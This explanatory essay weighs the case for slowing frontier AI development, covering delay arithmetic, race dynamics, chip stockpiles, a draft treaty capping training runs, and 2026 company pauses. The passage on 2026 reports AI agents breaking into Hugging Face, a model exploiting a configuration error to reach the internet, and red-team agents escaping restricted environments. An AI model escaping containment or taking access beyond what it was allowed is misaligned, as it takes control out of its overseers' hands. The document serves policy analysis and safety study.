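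## Slowing AI development when not everyone complies

Restrictions on a finished model limit who can use it. Some researchers, joined in 2026 by the heads of some AI companies, want to slow the development of more capable models. Any developer or government that kept building them would make the slowdown only partial. Proposals range from one company postponing a single training run to a treaty that would halt the largest runs everywhere, possibly for decades.

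### What the time is for

The main argument concerns *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want. Nobody yet knows how to do this for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but doesn't write on its behalf, argues that safety work takes time, and that developers without enough time will build systems they can't control. AI may soon do most alignment research, but that will take time too. He says that people who accept this danger as realistic and still reject any slowdown are in effect planning to die if a slowdown turns out to be necessary.

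Waiting also carries risks. People keep dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure, and humanity remains exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Carlsmith puts each person's risk of dying from such a disease at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks completely, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of losing control of AI by roughly 0.1 to 1 percentage points. The lower figure applies to someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future, and the higher one to someone who cares mainly about people alive now.

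Carlsmith thinks the first few years of delay would easily pass this test, because researchers would make the easiest discoveries then. By the same arithmetic, very long pauses are harder to justify when the danger is small. If the total risk were 1%, a delay could reduce it by at most one percentage point, and losses from waiting of 0.1% a year would cancel that gain within ten years.

Whether a short pause is enough depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment takes two years on average, a six-month pause gives a 22% chance of finishing it, as with the defences against misuse described earlier. If it takes ten years on average, the chance is 5%, and even a two-year pause gives only an 18% chance.

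### How long a leader can wait

A developer that is ahead can slow down on its own and use its lead to work on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". Suppose the leader is six months ahead and the follower keeps advancing at the leader's usual speed. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after six months. If the leader halves its speed, the follower takes a year to catch up, but the leader makes six months' progress in that time, so it still gains six months for safety work. A leader that wants to stay two months ahead can gain only four months.

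Copying can shorten the time a follower needs to catch up. A follower that steals the leader's newest model catches up at once, and one that learns from the leader's published models may progress twice as fast and catch up in three months instead of six. But once it has caught up, it has nobody left to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. If American developers stopped, Chinese developers might match their last models within seven months. Getting ahead would take 13 or 14 months if copying had taught them nothing of lasting use. They have surely learned something, so the real figure is probably between seven and 14 months.

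ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down alone with less risk to its lead than many people assume. Limiting American companies' compute would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power. If companies instead waited longer to release finished models, the lead might not shrink at all, because Chinese developers would have only older models to learn from. The delay would give testers more time, but it wouldn't slow companies' internal development of dangerous systems.

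In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they think the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. A pause by one country may therefore gain enough time to complete work that is nearly finished, but far too little if alignment takes a decade.

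### If the less careful developer takes the lead

The usual objection to a partial slowdown is that careful developers would stop and careless ones would win. People who make this objection often describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks this may be the wrong model, because a country that wins the race can still be destroyed by the AI it built.

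In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, a future led by your country 1, and a future led by the rival v. If the rival goes slowly and you race, the expected value is 0.5. If you both go slowly, and survival leads to a future midway in value between those two, the expected value is 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, which is higher if v is more than about 0.11. So if the rival goes slowly, going slowly is better for you too, unless you think a future led by the rival would be less than a ninth as good as one led by your country.

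If the rival races, waiting gives you 0.4v, while racing with an even chance of finishing first gives you 0.25 + 0.2v, which is higher for any v up to 1. Each side should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A country that assumes its rival will race may cause a race. A credible way to check whether the rival is racing may be enough to prevent one.

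The example depends on both governments believing in the danger. A government that sees no risk of extinction will want to race even if its rival waits, and Carlsmith admits that at least one of the real players may think this way. There are also more than two real players. He is more hopeful about companies within one country, because governments already make aircraft manufacturers and drug companies show that their products are safe before selling them.

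He also accepts that restraint could let authoritarian governments catch up with democracies or overtake them, and thinks people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. A treaty that froze AI development everywhere would avoid the problem in principle, but in practice a follower could use the time to catch up, especially if the treaty required the leader to share its methods.

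### Stored-up chips and ideas

A ban on large training runs doesn't stop factories from making chips or researchers from thinking of better methods. Developers could accumulate both during a pause and use them all at once when it ended. Carlsmith cites a published estimate that better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every eight months. If the number of chips also doubled every year, a two-year pause would end with four times as many chips, each able to achieve eight times as much. The first new training run could then be 32 times as powerful as the last one before the pause. Without the pause, this increase would have come in smaller steps, and people could have learned from each model before the next one was built.

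The estimate of 32 is probably too high. Researchers need a lot of computing power to test new methods, so progress should slow if the pause limits experiments too. Governments could also limit the supply of chips. Scher and colleagues would let the council that runs their proposed treaty cap yearly production, so that no country could stockpile chips and then withdraw. Even on the same assumptions, a short pause of six weeks would be followed by a jump of only about a fifth.

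Governments could also end a long pause gradually. Carlsmith would prefer safety standards that apply again at each new level of capability to one long pause followed by a return to racing. A gradual end would work if governments ended the pause on purpose. If the pause collapsed because someone cheated or withdrew, everyone would be in a hurry, and that is when the chips stockpiled during the pause would be most dangerous.

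### Who would control the pause

Somebody would have to decide who may train which models and check that everyone obeys. Carlsmith doesn't think this has to concentrate power much within a country. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft without building any, and manufacturers still compete.

Carlsmith is more worried about international controls, because there is no neutral body to run them. To show that its next model was safe, an American company might have to reveal its methods to an organisation with Chinese staff, and American officials would assume that those methods went straight to secret Chinese projects. Governments could avoid this by sharing everything in one joint project, or one country could become strong enough to impose its rules on the others. Either way, a few people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Checking for secret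 research as well as secret data centres would also require surveillance that he finds frightening in itself.

Scher and colleagues reply that power would be more concentrated without a treaty. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control it. Scher and colleagues propose to guard against abuse by defining the treaty's powers narrowly, sharing them among several countries and requiring openness.

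They are right to compare the treaty with what would probably happen without it. But their comparison assumes that a company could build a superintelligence that obeys its owners, while they also think companies are not on track to solve alignment in time. If they are right about alignment, racing would usually end in extinction, not dictatorship, which is a better reason to accept a powerful regulator. The concentration of power remains a serious drawback for anyone who thinks superintelligence is distant or fairly easy to control.

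### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026 dropped this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead, so in Carlsmith's terms it was still willing to burn a lead but no longer willing to drop out of the race.

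In July, employees of leading AI companies called for slower AI development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The first pauses came that summer, but a security failure caused them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. OpenAI said in August that it had soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also said the new security requirements had caused great cost and delay.

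OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with simulated attacks and expand its monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, while staff studied smaller models for evidence of alignment, and started it on 28 August.

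In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models again. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the flaws and tightened its network restrictions.

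Those 11 days were productive because the company found specific faults it could fix quickly. But outsiders have to take some of this on trust. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier that year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The pauses are also weak evidence of how fast anyone can solve alignment, which is a much harder problem than closing a route to the internet.

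In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a longer slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for gaining an extra year or two, partly through cooperation between companies and countries. President Trump vowed that month never to "stifle" AI. China dismissed the American companies' appeals as a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

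Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no safety incident had caused the delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, monitoring and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make theft harder. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the delay. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January.

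Six weeks is roughly a fifth of the American lead over China, so the delay does little to help Chinese developers. Anthropic may lose more ground to other American companies. By early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes it in *AI #197* as the latest frontier model, though he found it less useful in many ways. One company's delay can make its next model safer, but it can't slow frontier development much while the company's closest competitor continues.

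Amodei now wants American law to bind all the AI companies. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, independent evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, and slower frontier development overall. The speed limit would apply to the research itself, so delaying a product's release would not be enough to comply.

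OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies could measure the pace of AI development by scoring how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. They would agree not to go past a set score until they could monitor and understand their models well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives OpenAI's scores as about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its newest models, where lower is better. OpenAI calls the measure perplexity, but perplexity as usually defined can't fall below 1, so these figures must be on some other scale. The score stays useful for longer than most tests as models improve, but Pachocki concedes that it doesn't measure performance on the tasks people care about. Better reasoning techniques can also make a model more capable without changing its score, so a company could respect the limit and still build something more dangerous.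 Pachocki didn't propose a first limit, and no company has made a binding commitment to one.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this is too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and because Amodei believes companies can build it safely. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. He expects alignment to take many years, so he thinks a lead of a few months can't be enough. Amodei seems to think a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small.

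### A treaty to halt the largest training runs

Lifland names as one option for such a deal the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing models. The halt would last until researchers had a strong record of solving alignment problems and broadly agreed that their methods worked, which might take decades.

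The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that it used only permitted methods. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would have covered the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations. A separate limit of 10^23 operations would stop people from greatly improving older models they had already downloaded.

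To enforce the treaty, governments would have to find the chips. Anyone could own as many as 16 H100s, or their equivalent, without supervision. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Larger clusters would have to be in declared facilities, where inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and repeated calculations to check what the chips were doing. The treaty would also track new chips from the factory onwards and block sales to countries outside it.

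Scher and colleagues expect to find the largest clusters first. The table compares their timetable with the time each cluster would need to reach the banned level, assuming it runs at half its maximum speed.

| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Target for registering all clusters above this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
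| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Authorities would thus aim to find each cluster at about the time it could first break the ban. The draft treaty is stricter, giving members 120 days to declare every cluster of more than 16 chips. The plan is weakest on small clusters, which are harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find 10,000 chips in one place, are unsure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. Chinese dealers in smuggled chips typically handle orders of 200 or 300, which would be enough to reach the limit in six to eight weeks.

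However, a developer could break the limit without building a superintelligence. A thousand hidden chips could do about 3 × 10^25 operations in a year, ten times as many as it took to train DeepSeek-V3, and companies have already trained larger models without a catastrophe. The limit is deliberately low because nobody knows what size of training run would be dangerous. The treaty could therefore tolerate some cheating at first. The danger depends on the number of hidden chips rather than their share of the world's stock, so hiding even 1% could be too much.

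This margin disappears as methods improve. If the computation needed for a capability falls by two-thirds every year, then after three years the 16 chips that anyone may own could produce a model equivalent to a banned one in about 27 days instead of two years. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and they would monitor compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

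Carlsmith doubts that one country could verify another's research well enough, pointing to the Soviet Union's hidden germ weapons programme. If methods keep improving at the rate he cites, a cheater with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Uncertainty about that rate alone widens the first estimate to between about one and a half and almost four years. He concludes that a treaty based mainly on chips could hold for at least a few years but would be hard to sustain for decades. Even a few years would be far more time than any company could gain by slowing down until its rivals caught up.

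A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. If a country openly broke the rules or began a dangerous project outside the treaty, members could respond with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, air strikes. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. But after those strikes, inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, and a treaty on chips would depend even more on inspectors. The threat of force might deter cheating, but using force could end the inspections.

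Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to sign such a treaty. They suggest starting with hotlines between American and Chinese officials, declarations of large data centres, and research on how to verify what chips are doing.

### When it could become too late

Governments that wait for clearer evidence of danger may find that they can no longer slow AI down. *The Closing Window*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, identifies several ways this could happen. Chips could spread to too many places to track, methods could improve until dangerous training needs few chips, or someone could release a catastrophically dangerous model. The last would be the hardest to reverse if the model's weights were public.

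The paper warns that governments may not be able to tell when they have passed the point of no return. It therefore recommends acting early, with measures that have relatively small downsides now and keep a later slowdown possible. Carlsmith similarly argues for "building the brakes" before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

People can use a deadline that no one can see to justify almost any restriction, so the burden of each measure matters. A register of large chip clusters would be a fairly light burden and would be useful even to a government that never ordered a pause. A ban on research would be a heavy burden from the first day, and people who doubt the danger have much less reason to accept it as a precaution.
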